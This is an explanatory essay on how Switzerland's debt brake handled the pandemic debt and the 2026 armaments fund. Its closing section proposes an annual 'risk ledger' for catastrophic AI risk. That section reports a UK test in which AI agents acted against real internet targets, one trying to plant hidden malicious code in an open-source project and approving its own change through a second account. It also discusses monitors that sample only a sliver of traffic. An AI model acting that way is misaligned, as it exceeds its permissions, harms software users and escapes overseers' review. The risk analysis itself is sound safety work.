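The power to extend was not in the government's bill. Benteli and Giger (2024) recount in *Ergänzungsregel zur Schuldenbremse (BRG 08.068)* that the Council of States added it in December 2008. The finance ministry had considered it unnecessary, arguing that a fiscal rule should be written for the normal case, but the finance minister gave way. In the National Council, members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party wanted a period of four years, while the left and the Greens wanted ten. The left opposed the whole bill. A Social Democrat in the Council of States said it was the wrong moment to tighten fiscal policy, because a financial crisis was under way and there was little experience of the debt brake. The bill passed by 129 votes to 61 in the National Council and 33 to 9 in the Council of States.

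The six-year repayment period restarts whenever the deficit grows by more than 0.5 percent of the ceiling. Suppose the account has a deficit of CHF 3 billion at the end of 2010, due by 2016. By 2014 Parliament has reduced it to 1 billion, but in 2015 a flood adds another billion. The whole 2 billion is now due by 2021. A costly emergency every few years might postpone the deadline indefinitely.

A separate schedule for each emergency would avoid this. The Bundesrat's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes (Abbau der coronabedingten Verschuldung)* (2022), the dispatch on repaying the pandemic debt, rejects that idea as needlessly complex and hard to explain.

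By the end of 2019 the account had a credit of CHF 4.3 billion, so the pandemic was the first serious test of the repayment rule.

### The cost of the pandemic

In 2020 Parliament approved CHF 30.8 billion of extraordinary spending, of which the government used 14.7 billion, according to the Eidgenössische Finanzverwaltung's *Vernehmlassungsverfahren zur Änderung des Finanzhaushaltgesetzes* (2021). In 2021 it spent another 12.3 billion, a little under 60 percent of what Parliament had approved. Officials debit the account only for actual spending, not for unused approvals. Even so, the balance fell from a credit of 4.3 billion to a deficit of 20.3 billion in two years.

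The Confederation's gross debt rose much less, from about CHF 97 billion at the end of 2019 to 109 billion at the end of 2021. The Bundesrat explains that in 2020 the government covered around 9 billion of its 16 billion deficit by running down cash and other financial assets. In 2021 it set aside 5.1 billion for withholding tax refunds, which counts as lost spending power but not as gross debt. The rise in gross debt therefore leaves out about half of the cost.

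In September 2020, before anyone knew the final bill, Parliament instructed the government to propose a way of dealing with the debt without tax rises or savings packages. This practically ruled out the existing law, which required repayment within six years. With an expected deficit of up to CHF 30 billion, that would have taken surpluses of up to 5 billion a year. The government hoped the National Bank would supply 1.3 billion of this from its profits, but up to 3.7 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of federal spending, would still have had to come from savings or new taxes.

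### The options for repayment

The government's 2022 dispatch compares five options:

| Option | How the deficit would disappear | Time needed | Savings or tax rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | Surpluses planned in the budget | 6 years | Up to CHF 3.7 billion a year |
| Future surpluses | Underspending and National Bank profits | 11 to 13 years | None planned |
| Half offset | Half against the credit in the compensation account, the rest from future surpluses | 6 to 7 years | None planned |
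| Full offset | As much as possible against that credit | Mostly at once | None at first, but almost no reserve left |
| Suspension | Parliament cancels the pandemic debits | At once | None |

The offset would change the balances of the two accounts without moving any money. At the end of 2021 the compensation account had a credit of CHF 23.5 billion. If the pandemic left a deficit of 25 billion in the other account, Parliament could cancel half of it and reduce the credit by 12.5 billion. The Confederation would owe its lenders as much as before, but the law would no longer require it to pay back that 12.5 billion.

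The business federation economiesuisse called this a trick. Its *Augenwischerei bei den Corona-Schulden* argues that one franc can repay only one franc of debt. The surpluses in the compensation account had already reduced the old debt, so they could not reduce the new debt as well.

That is true of the debt itself, but it does not settle what the Confederation ought to repay. The constitution requires balance over time, and the Bundesrat uses the two accounts to check whether the Confederation achieves it. Their combined balance was still a credit of CHF 3.2 billion at the end of 2021, so on that measure the Confederation had saved slightly more than the pandemic had cost so far. The government's legal analysis found a one-off offset constitutional if outside circumstances justified it and the compensation account did not become negative. So Parliament could legitimately have chosen either,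 depending on how much debt it wanted the country to have.

Most of the parties, cantons and associations that the government consulted, including 18 cantons, wanted at least a partial offset. The left, the Greens and the Green Liberals wanted to offset everything. The government still proposed to repay the full amount from future surpluses, because it wanted to interfere as little as possible with the debt brake and to restore the country's strong financial position before the next crisis.

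### How the deadline became 2035

Parliament took two attempts to decide, as Heidelberger (2025) describes in *Bundesrätlicher Vorschlag zum Abbau der Covid-19-Schulden (BRG 22.020)*. In June 2022 the National Council chose the half offset and passed the amended bill by 133 votes to 51.

The government then said that, on the figures available in June, the National Bank would pay out nothing for that year. The plan depended on the bank for more than half of the yearly repayment, and members of the Council of States pointed out that repayment would now take much longer. The Council still rejected the offset, by 28 votes to 16. Finance minister Ueli Maurer told members that the compensation account was only a statistic and that an offset would signal a readiness to loosen fiscal policy. Supporters of the offset replied that clearing the pandemic debt quickly would give Parliament more freedom.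 The National Council then reversed its position by 105 votes to 83.

The final votes were 152 to 23 in the National Council and 45 to 0 in the Council of States. The deadline moved to the end of 2035, and Parliament can extend it to 2039 if special developments outside the government's control require it. The Federal Council gives a severe recession as an example. A large new emergency could also move the deadline without a vote by Parliament, because the old restart rule still applies. If extraordinary spending in 2032 increased the deficit by more than 0.5 percent of the ceiling, a new six-year period would run until 2038.

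### The crediting rule since 2023

Under the old law, the ordinary budget could contribute to the amortisation account only through surpluses that Parliament had planned. These were small, averaging less than CHF 100 million a year from 2007 to 2021.

Since 1 February 2023, the whole structural surplus, including unused credits and unexpected receipts, has gone to the amortisation account under Article 17e of the Act, as long as the compensation account has no deficit. Based on past experience, the government expected to underspend by about CHF 1 billion a year. Together with CHF 1.3 billion a year from the National Bank, this would reduce the amortisation account's deficit by CHF 2.3 billion a year.

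Structural surpluses reduce the pandemic deficit in the amortisation account, but structural deficits still go to the compensation account, where they use up old credit instead of increasing the pandemic deficit. If the Confederation has a structural surplus of CHF 1 billion one year and a structural deficit of CHF 1 billion the next, the amortisation account improves by 1 billion and the compensation account worsens by the same amount, so there is no net repayment over the two years.

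The structural deficits of 2022 and 2023 took CHF 2.0 billion from the compensation account, and the surpluses of 2024 and 2025 added CHF 2.8 billion to the amortisation account. Over the four years, the ordinary budget produced a net structural surplus of only about CHF 0.8 billion. The other CHF 2.0 billion of apparent repayment amounts to an offset against the compensation account's old credit, an approach Parliament had rejected.

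The effect will continue even if forecasts are right on average. Suppose offices underspend by CHF 1 billion a year and forecasting errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 billion. Each year, officials would on average credit about 1.4 billion to the amortisation account and debit about 0.4 billion to the compensation account. The pandemic deficit would appear to shrink 40 percent faster than the ordinary budget was repaying it.

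### The pace so far

The Bundesrat lists what has moved the account since 2021:

| CHF million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at start of year | −9,789 | −20,276 | −26,456 | −27,216 | −26,792 |
| Extraordinary spending | −12,331 | −3,998 | −1,070 | −1,153 | −1,536 |
| Extraordinary receipts | 1,535 | 1,592 | 310 | 256 | 610 |
| Credit from the ordinary budget | 309 | – | – | 1,321 | 1,446 |
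| Reduction by decree | – | −3,774 | – | – | – |
| Balance at end of year | −20,276 | −26,456 | −27,216 | −26,792 | −26,271 |

To clear the deficit by the end of 2035, the Confederation has to reduce it by about CHF 2.6 billion a year for ten years. In 2024 and 2025, it reduced the deficit by an average of about 470 million a year. At that rate, it would finish around 2081. Even with the extension to 2039, it would have to reduce the deficit by almost 1.9 billion a year.

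New extraordinary spending is one reason for the slow start. The Confederation has booked much of the cost of protecting Ukrainian refugees as extraordinary, and in 2025 it also gave the federal railways CHF 850 million to make up for pandemic losses. Low payments from the National Bank are another reason. The bank paid the Confederation nothing in 2023 and 2024, and its additional distribution in 2025 was CHF 333 million, about a quarter of what the plan assumed. Old banknotes that nobody had exchanged brought in a further CHF 237 million that year.

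Without the new spending, credits to the account at the 2024–2025 average of CHF 1.8 billion a year would clear today's deficit by about 2040. But this average includes the temporary tax windfall from Geneva. The structural surplus of 2024 was less unusual, though it also came more from receipts than from spending restraint. According to the Federal Finance Administration's *Dispatch on the 2024 State Financial Statements* (2025), receipts that year exceeded the budget for the first time in five years.

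New extraordinary spending should fall over the next two years. The Federal Finance Administration puts extraordinary spending on Ukrainian refugees at CHF 470 million in the 2026 budget and expects none from 2027, when the ordinary budget covers the cost. It also expects an additional 333 million a year from the National Bank. That would leave about 2.3 billion a year to come from the ordinary budget. The ordinary budget's structural surpluses averaged about 1.6 billion a year from 2007 to 2021, after later corrections, and the largest unexpected receipts came early in that period.

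### A debt on the books and a later deadline

Parliament had several chances to remove the pandemic debt from the account but never did. In 2020 the National Council's finance committee proposed keeping the costs out of the account. According to Heidelberger, it withdrew the motion without comment in September 2021, after officials had booked the costs for 2020. Parliament also rejected the offset, and the government never put suspension to a vote. The European Union, by contrast, suspended its deficit and debt rules in 2020.

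The record still influences decisions. During preparation of the 2026 budget, some politicians wanted to spend the roughly CHF 330 million expected from the National Bank, but economiesuisse reports that the parliamentary committees decided to keep it for debt repayment.

The rule has been much weaker as a constraint on spending. Parliament doubled the repayment period at the first large test, because keeping to six years would have required painful cuts. It had good reasons to allow more time, since the six-year rule was not written with a deficit of this size in mind and provided for extensions. But the government justified the longer period mainly by the need to protect the economic recovery. Its own finance officials described that recovery as strong by August 2021, so this was a better argument for delaying the cuts than for avoiding them.

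The new plan also requires less than it appears to. Under the old law, underspending would have reduced the debt in addition to the six-year repayment, whereas the new law counts it as the repayment. The National Bank's additional distributions are a real contribution, because as ordinary receipts they would have raised the expenditure ceiling. So far they have fallen well short of the plan.

If offices underspend by CHF 1 billion a year, the National Bank pays 333 million a year and no new emergency occurs, the deficit will still be about CHF 17 billion at the end of 2032. Clearing it in the remaining three years would take 5.6 billion a year. About 4.3 billion of that would have to come from spending cuts or higher taxes, more than the 3.7 billion Parliament considered too painful in 2022. The extension to 2039 would not obviously apply, since slow repayment is not in itself an event outside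 the government's control. Parliament would then have to find that 4.3 billion a year or change the Act again.

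## Has spending been moved outside the account?

Switzerland has moved spending outside the account, though mostly in the open. The compensation account covers only ordinary spending, so spending under any other heading can't push it into deficit. Parliament can use this mainly by declaring spending extraordinary or by setting up a fund that can borrow. Both options have come up in the argument over how to pay for the army, which Parliament had still not settled in early December 2026.

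### Extraordinary spending and borrowing funds

Suppose the ceiling is CHF 85 billion, the budget already uses all of it, and Parliament wants to buy air defence systems for another 3 billion. To fit the purchase in the ordinary budget, Parliament would have to cut 3 billion elsewhere. If it declares the purchase extraordinary, it doesn't have to make those cuts that year, but officials debit the 3 billion to the amortisation account.

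With a borrowing fund, the federal treasury lends the fund CHF 3 billion and the fund pays the manufacturer. Only the money the Confederation pays into the fund counts as ordinary spending, so the loan does not affect the ceiling, and neither account shows a debit. The Confederation is still CHF 3 billion worse off, because it has to borrow the money or run down its cash.

A fund that cannot borrow is fairly harmless because it changes the timing of spending but not the total. It can pay out only what the budget has already paid in, and each payment into it counted against the ceiling at the time.

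Switzerland has used a borrowing fund before. In 1998 voters approved a fund for large railway projects, including the new Alpine tunnels. The fund could borrow from the Confederation when construction costs ran ahead of its income, and it built up a debt of several billion francs. Its successor, the rail infrastructure fund, took over that debt in 2016 and has been paying it off. This is a good precedent for borrowing funds, but it was unusual. The rail fund was older than the debt brake, so nobody had designed it to get round the rule, and voters approved it together with the earmarked taxes that would repay its loans.

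### The costs of protecting people from Ukraine

From 2023 to 2025, the Confederation booked at most CHF 2.9 billion of refugee costs as extraordinary. That figure is all its extraordinary spending in those years except the payment to the federal railways.

In 2022 the label was easy to defend, since nobody in Bern could control the war or the number of people who fled it. By 2026 the costs were in their fifth year, officials could plan for them, and the spending looked more and more like a regular task. But the label was still defensible, because the test in the Financial Budget Act is whether the Confederation can control a development, not whether it could have foreseen it.

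Classifying the refugee costs as extraordinary spared Parliament some hard choices. The Federal Council had already found savings of about CHF 2.5 billion for the 2024 budget, and it would have had to find up to CHF 1.15 billion more if the refugee costs had been in the ordinary budget. That year's structural surplus turned out to be CHF 1.32 billion, enough to cover the whole amount, but nobody knew this when Parliament voted.

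This case weakened the rule only a little. The amortisation account recorded every franc, and Parliament has to pay the money back by 2035. The costs also return to the ordinary budget when the government's draft for 2027 has only CHF 185 million of room under the ceiling, and a government that wanted to abuse the label would have kept it for another year.

### The rejected CHF 15 billion fund

In 2024 the security policy committee of the Council of States proposed something much larger, a "fund for security and peace" of CHF 15 billion. About two thirds would have gone to the army and the rest to Ukraine. The Confederation would have booked the money as extraordinary spending.

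The business federation economiesuisse opposed the plan in *Schuldenbremse darf nicht ausgehebelt werden*, arguing that it would bypass the debt brake, contradict the constitution's aim and set a precedent. It said the Confederation was not short of money, because federal receipts had grown by more than CHF 30 billion since the debt brake began, faster than the economy.

Extraordinary spending is exempt from the yearly ceiling but is still charged to the amortisation account, which had a deficit of CHF 27.2 billion at the end of 2023. Another 15 billion would have raised that deficit to about 42 billion. Unless Parliament exempted the new fund from repayment, the Confederation would have had to pay off about CHF 3.5 billion a year until 2035 instead of 2.3 billion, and it has not managed even the lower amount. So economiesuisse exaggerated on the legal point but was probably right about the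 practical effect.

The label was also harder to justify for the army than for the refugees. Switzerland could not control the war, but Parliament could decide how fast to rebuild the army, and the purchases would take years. The full Council of States clearly rejected its own committee's plan in June 2024, as economiesuisse reported in *Ständerat stärkt Sicherheit unter Einhaltung der Schuldenbremse* (2024). The majority wanted to strengthen the army within the debt brake by giving it priority over other spending.

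### The armaments fund of 2026

Two years later, the government concluded that priorities alone would not be enough. In March 2026 the defence ministry, known as the VBS, published a plan for a temporary tax rise and a fund that could borrow. VBS's *Bundesbeschluss über die Finanzierung von Rüstungsausgaben der Armee* (2026) puts the extra need at CHF 31 billion over ten years:

- 18 billion for additional weapons and higher prices on the arms market
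- 10 billion for purchases that the government had planned but not yet funded
- 3 billion for civilian security, such as cyber defence, intelligence and border protection

To pay for this, the government proposed raising value added tax (VAT) by 0.8 percentage points from 2028 to 2037, which it expected to bring in CHF 32.8 billion. The revenue would go into the fund, together with part of the existing armaments budget, and the fund would pay for all of the army's weapons, equipment and ammunition. Parliament would still approve the purchases and cap the fund's spending each year.

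The case for borrowing is that the largest bills would arrive in the first few years, while the tax revenue would arrive evenly over ten. According to the VBS, manufacturers want at least a third of the price when a country places an order, prices have risen by up to 40 percent, and delivery can take up to six years. A country that cannot make the down payment goes to the back of the queue.

The Bundesversammlung's draft *Bundesgesetz über den Rüstungsfonds* (2026) would let the fund borrow up to CHF 6 billion from the federal treasury, at an interest rate that covers the Confederation's costs. The fund would have to repay each loan within seven years. If the tax rise began in 2028, the borrowing limit would fall by CHF 1 billion a year from the end of 2032 and reach zero at the end of 2037, when the tax rise expires. The law would take effect only if the people and the cantons approved the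 tax rise.

CHF 6 billion is above the amount at which Article 17's three-year deadline begins to apply. The fund's loans could run for up to seven years, but the fund would have to repay them in full by a fixed date. Article 17 does not require this for most of a deficit.

### Does the fund comply with Article 126?

The VBS argues that the fund respects the debt brake because repayment within a reasonable time is certain, since the tax revenue is reserved for the fund and the borrowing limit is tied to that revenue, at about twice the yearly average.

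This is a good answer to the first paragraph of Article 126, which requires income and expenditure to balance over time, but a weaker one to the second, which limits spending each year. The fund exists so that the Confederation can spend more in the early years than the ceiling would allow. If a promise to repay within ten years were enough, Parliament could put roads, universities or farm subsidies into similar funds, and the yearly ceiling would gradually stop limiting spending.

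The fund would also be easier to set up than an exception to the ceiling, because an ordinary law needs a majority only of those voting, not of all members. The VBS concluded that the fund law did not fall under the "spending brake", a separate rule that requires a majority of all members for larger new expenditure. Opponents can still force a referendum on the law.

After Russia attacked Ukraine in 2022, Germany took the more direct step of changing its constitution to exempt a special fund for its armed forces from its debt brake. The fund was worth EUR 100 billion and financed by borrowing. The VBS reports that it supplied about EUR 24 billion of the EUR 86 billion available to the German military in 2025. The Swiss plan is far smaller and, unlike the German fund, came with a new tax to repay the loans.

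### Ways to avoid the tax

Much of the argument in 2026 was about whether the army could get the money without the tax. A motion in Parliament asked the government to find a reserve of CHF 10 billion by 2035 without raising taxes or breaching the debt brake. The government examined two sources and rejected both.

The first option was to sell shares in Swisscom. This would have raised a little over CHF 5 billion once but forgone about CHF 200 million a year in dividends, and the government wanted to keep its majority in a company that runs critical infrastructure. The second was to use profits from the National Bank. The VBS warned that giving this money to the army would endanger repayment of the pandemic debt or increase the structural deficits.

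The centre-right FDP had supported parts of the government's plan in a June working paper, *Arbeitspapier Armeefinanzierung* (2026). In August, Lercher reported in *Hauptsache keine Steuern* (2026) that the party was putting the army budget ahead of the debt brake to avoid a tax rise, and that the federal administration considered this unlawful.

Under the Act, Parliament would have had to declare the spending extraordinary to lift the ceiling, and a ten-year purchasing programme that the government has costed in advance is hardly an exceptional development outside its control. Large purchases under that label would also have kept restarting the six-year repayment period for the pandemic debt. A restart in 2037 would have moved the deadline to 2043.

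Unexpected tax revenue offered another way to fund the army, and this one was legal. In May, economiesuisse accepted a VAT rise of up to 0.5 percentage points, as long as the fund strictly observed the debt brake (*Verteidigungsfähigkeit ist ein wichtiger Standortfaktor*, 2026). By August, it argued that company taxes had made a tax rise unnecessary (*Steuerbeiträge der Unternehmen machen Armeefinanzierung ohne Steuererhöhung möglich*, 2026). The government had raised its revenue forecasts by up to CHF 2 billion. It now expected a surplus instead of a deficit for 2026, and proposed almost CHF 1 billion of additional arms purchases that year.

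Such purchases can stay inside the debt brake, because higher receipts also raise the recalculated ceiling. But they show that the accounts can fail to collect a windfall. An unexpected billion is credited to the amortisation account and reduces the pandemic debt if Parliament does nothing, but a government that notices the money early enough can ask for a supplementary credit and spend it before the year ends. economiesuisse still expected some surplus for debt repayment, but nearly a billion less than there might have been.

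### The votes of early December

The government cut its proposed VAT rise from 0.8 to 0.5 percentage points after the consultation. In August the finance committee of the Council of States proposed a lower rise and a different way of funding the programme, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss committee backs lower VAT rise to fund army rearmament* (2026). In October the National Council's finance committee opposed any rise, according to Fehlmann's *Kommission stellt sich gegen höhere Mehrwertsteuer für die Rüstung* (2026).

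On 1 December the National Council overruled its committee. It followed the Council of States in choosing a VAT rise of 0.2 percentage points and rejected the government's 0.5, according to Ballmer (2026) in *Armeefinanzierung*. Voters had turned down another VAT rise only two days earlier (*Nationalrat will für Rüstungsausgaben Mehrwertsteuer erhöhen*, 2026).

Based on the government's estimates for a rise of 0.8 points, a rise of 0.2 points would bring in about CHF 0.8 billion a year, or roughly 8 billion over ten years. If Parliament kept the original ratio of borrowing to revenue, the fund could borrow only about CHF 1.6 billion. A limit of CHF 6 billion would be more than seven times the yearly revenue.

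The National Council wanted the fund to start only once the tax was secure, as the government had originally planned. On 2 December the Council of States voted by 28 to 15, with one abstention, to let it start earlier. Moneycab's *Ständerat will Rüstungsfonds bei Nein zu Mehrwertsteuer kürzen* (2026) describes the compromise proposed by Benedikt Würth of the Centre party. If the tax rise failed, the fund's maximum amount would fall by CHF 800 million a year until Parliament found another solution, and the government would have to propose a revision within a year.

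Mathias Zopfi, a Green who spoke for the committee, defended this mainly as a matter of urgency. Voters will probably not decide on the tax until 2028, while a referendum on the fund alone could take place in June 2027. Separating the two would also save the fund if voters rejected the tax. Zopfi expected the fund to reach CHF 10 to 12 billion even without the tax. He admitted that the approach was somewhat risky for the federal finances.

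Franziska Roth, a Social Democrat, replied that taking on debt before the revenue was secure would indirectly undermine the debt brake and increase pressure for cuts in agriculture, education, research and transfers to the cantons. Brigitte Häberli-Koller of the Centre party wanted to follow the National Council, saying that a financially clean solution was now available. Her proposal lost by 15 votes to 29.

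The parties partly reversed their usual roles. The Social Democrats had opposed the debt brake in 2001, and one of them was now defending it. The FDP and the Swiss People's Party, which normally favour strict fiscal rules, argued for separating the fund from the tax. Both sides seem to have cared at least as much about the tax and the army as about the debt brake.

Roth's objection is the stronger one, because the government based its constitutional argument on the link between the loans and the tax. Würth's compromise would limit the damage, because a cut of CHF 800 million a year is about what the tax would have raised, so the fund would not keep spending money it had no prospect of receiving. But the cut would come only after the vote. If the fund had already borrowed CHF 2 billion for down payments, it would still owe the money, and the army would still have contracts to complete. Repayment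 would then have to come out of the ordinary budget, where it would count against the ceiling and compete with all other spending.

Even so, this would delay payment rather than avoid the rule, provided Parliament kept the repayment dates. Its record is mixed, since it doubled the repayment period for the pandemic debt before the first deadline.

### Parliament as the main safeguard

The largest attempt to get round the ceiling was stopped by the Council of States in 2024. The government refused to redirect the National Bank's profits. The federal administration's legal objection probably helped against the FDP's idea, but it was an opinion that Parliament was free to ignore.

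The Council of States has since become more willing to take risks. In 2024 it rejected extraordinary spending of CHF 15 billion, but two years later it voted to let a smaller fund begin before the tax to fund it was secure. In between, the security situation worsened and attempts to save money elsewhere met strong resistance. The spending ceiling was no looser, so politicians looked for ways round it.

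After the vote of 2 December, the chambers still had to agree on whether the fund must wait for the tax. If they separate the two, opponents can force a referendum on the fund, and voters could approve the loans in 2027 and then in 2028 reject the tax meant to repay them.

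## How could a ledger of this kind work for catastrophic AI risk?

Under a risk ledger, an AI developer would start each year with a limit on the estimated probability that its systems cause a catastrophe. After the year ended, analysts would estimate that probability again with better information, and any excess over the limit would lower the limits of the following years.

No published proposal seems to use the Swiss compensation account as a model for AI, so the design below is an untested analogy. A few papers adapt budgets from other fields. *Quantified Risk Budgeting* draws on nuclear power, aviation, finance and carbon markets. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the total allowable risk of an AI system among its datasets, hardware and models, and continually updates estimates of how much of its share each is using.

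The most similar proposal is *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), which describes accounts for fleets of AI agents in which risky actions use up a fixed budget. A hard budget can block an action before it takes effect, while an advisory one only reconciles the accounts later and "cannot enforce safety". The Swiss rule combines a ceiling before the year with an account after it, and an AI ledger would need both.

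### What exists in 2026

A ledger needs a numerical limit and numerical estimates, and frontier AI has few of either. The British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require the developer to add safeguards when a model reaches a certain ability, such as helping people build biological weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published safety policies and reports that every policy it first covered in 2024 had such thresholds.

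Many developers also argue from marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines, so a ledger could not add up their figures. If each developer compared its new model with its rivals' latest ones, all of them could report almost no added risk while total risk kept rising.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework a score of 4 percent for setting a risk tolerance, because the framework refers to "severe harm" and "acceptable" risk without defining either. The paper recommends that the company state the most risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity.

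Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps them comply with the AI Act, commit to more. In Commitment 4, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, they promise to specify criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must set measurable criteria in advance, so they cannot relax them just before a release. But developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, and the criteria refer to what models can do, so they need not include a probability.

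*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models the harm from a set of cyberattack scenarios without AI, then uses scores on hacking benchmarks to adjust the model for current AI abilities. It links the steps of each attack in a Bayesian network, a model of connected probabilities, and samples from the network to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm. A ledger could use this method, but it would need to estimate the yearly probability of a catastrophe from every cause.

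Anthropic's published risk reports come closest to a series of yearly entries. The company's website describes them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the headline ratings are words:

| Published | What Anthropic rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Misalignment, models deployed as of summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Very low |
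| April 2026 | Misalignment, Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, as of February | Low, revised from very low |

The first rating comes from Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), and the third from Anthropic's update on the risks of Mythos Preview. Misalignment here means that a model itself acts against its developers' intentions. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that no strict definition separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". A reader can see that the risk went up, but not whether it doubled or grew tenfold. Words are also easy to mix up. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document on two new models because it described their alignment risk as "low", while the detailed section described it as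 "very low".

The last row of the table is the closest thing so far to an entry in a risk ledger, because it shows a developer raising an earlier estimate. However, the company's procedure for these reports does not lower later limits after such a revision.

### The Swiss parts, one by one

| Swiss debt brake | Risk ledger |
|---|---|
| Expenditure ceiling | Yearly limit on the estimated probability of catastrophe |
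| Budget using forecasts | Estimate before training or release |
| Recalculation with actual receipts | Re-estimate after the year, using incidents, audits and new tests |
| Debit to the compensation account | Amount by which the re-estimate exceeds the yearly limit |
| Lower ceilings in later years | Lower risk limits in later years |
| Three-year deadline above 6 percent of spending | Deadline for debits above a set size |
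| Extraordinary spending and its amortisation account | Emergency allowance with its own account |

The cyclical factor has no obvious counterpart in AI risk. Developers might ask for a higher limit when competition is fierce, but that is probably when they are most tempted to neglect safety.

The threshold for faster correction would have to be much higher than Switzerland's 6 percent, because estimates of AI risk are far less precise than that. If the yearly limit were 10 units of risk, a 6 percent threshold would be 0.6 units. Suppose the threshold is 5 units instead. After a debit of 20, the developer would have to clear the 15 units above the threshold within three years, which would lower its yearly limit from 10 to 5 for those years.

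A debit of 40 would be too large for this schedule. Clearing 35 of it in three years would require lowering each year's limit by almost 12, but the limit is only 10. The rules would have to provide for this in advance, for instance by stopping new training and releases until the re-estimators agreed on a longer schedule.

The emergency clause needs narrower wording than the Swiss one, which covers exceptional developments outside the government's control. Under similar wording, a developer could invoke the clause whenever a rival released a model, which happens often. A large cyberattack would be a better reason to invoke it, if the authorities wanted a company to run a powerful unreleased model to find and repair the flaws. An outside body would approve the extra risk by a qualified majority and record it in a separate account, with a fixed deadline for offsetting it.

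Anthropic already requires stricter approval for one kind of exception. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, normally approve a risk report. But if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

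### A five-year example

In this example, one unit is 0.01 percent, or a 1 in 10,000 chance. The yearly limit is 10 units, or 0.1 percent, which is roughly what a budget of 1 percent over ten years allows. Before the first year, analysts estimate the developer's risk at 9 units, so its plans comply. After the year, they revise the estimate to 14. The developer goes 4 units into debit, and to offset this, the next two yearly limits fall from 10 to 8.

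| Year | Limit | First estimate | Re-estimate | Change in the ledger | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 14 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 | +2 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 8 | +2 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 43 | 50 | | |

As in Switzerland, the entries compare each result with the normal limit of 10, so a developer that keeps to a limit of 8 works off 2 units. The re-estimates total 50 units, or 0.5 percent, which is the five-year budget. If each limit had been reset to 10 and the developer had used it fully, the total would have been 54.

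Adding the yearly risks is not quite correct, because a catastrophe in the fourth year can only be the first one if none happened in the first three. The exact probability of at least one catastrophe is

$$1-(1-0.0014)(1-0.0008)^2(1-0.001)^2 \approx 0.00499$$

or 49.9 units. With risks this small, the error does not matter. With a risk of 10 percent a year it would, because the sum over five years would be 50 percent and the true figure 41 percent.

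The example assumes that the re-estimate is ready when the next limit takes effect, but in practice it could take much longer. Anthropic revised its February rating after six months, because of a gap that had opened in May 2025.

### What evidence could justify a debit?

A year without a catastrophe is almost no evidence of how risky that year was. If the true risk was 4 units, the chance of getting through the year safely was 99.96 percent. If it was 54 units, the chance was still 99.46 percent. So a debit has to be based on smaller events that would be more common if the risk were high.

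Suppose analysts see a 90 percent chance that a developer's safeguards are good, which would put the year's risk at 4, and a 10 percent chance that they are poor, which would put it at 54. The average is 9, the first estimate in the example. Then analysts learn of an incident that is 2.25 times as likely with poor safeguards as with good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of poor safeguards rises from 10 to 20 percent, and the average rises to 14. So one moderately informative incident can justify the whole debit of 4, even if it hurt nobody. The weak point is the figure of 54, which comes from judgement, because analysts cannot check it against incidents of this kind.

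The most useful incidents for such a ledger are those reported with a count of the times nothing happened. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real targets on the internet, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Claude Mythos 5 and 2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to add hidden malicious code to an open-source project and used a second account to approve its own change.

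Ten out of 122 is about 8 percent, but the testers had removed the normal safeguards and given the models internet access. To estimate the risk of catastrophe from that rate, analysts would have to multiply it by the chances that the safeguards fail in normal use, that nobody notices in time, and that the action leads to something far worse. They have much less evidence for those probabilities.

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of such incidents, although it thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* attributes the change to uncertainty. A ledger could also book a debit for increased uncertainty. Suppose the analysts' middle estimate is 4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 20. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is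 about 6.5. If the range widens to between 0.4 and 40 while the middle estimate stays at 4, the average rises to about 10.7, which is above the limit. The ledger should use the average because it is the overall probability once the uncertainty is included. The rules should settle this before anyone knows whom it will hurt.

The February rating was revised after a safeguard failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 people produced roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped any record being kept of what they would have caught. When Anthropic found out, it had another model search the stored conversations. The Next Web reports that staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from deliberate testing or from Anthropic's own teams, and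 found no clearly concerning misuse.

The re-estimate should be the risk a well-informed analyst would have given at the start of the year, had they known the real state of the safeguards. A developer would therefore be charged for a gap even if it apparently did no harm. If the re-estimate used full hindsight, the risk of every year that ended safely would be zero, and no one would ever book a debit. Anthropic also concluded from the gap that other problems it does not know about are now more likely.

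A clean record is only weak evidence that risk is low. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's monitors sampled 0.2 percent of the type of traffic in which the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating happened. A random sample of that size misses, on average, 499 out of 500 problems that occur only once.

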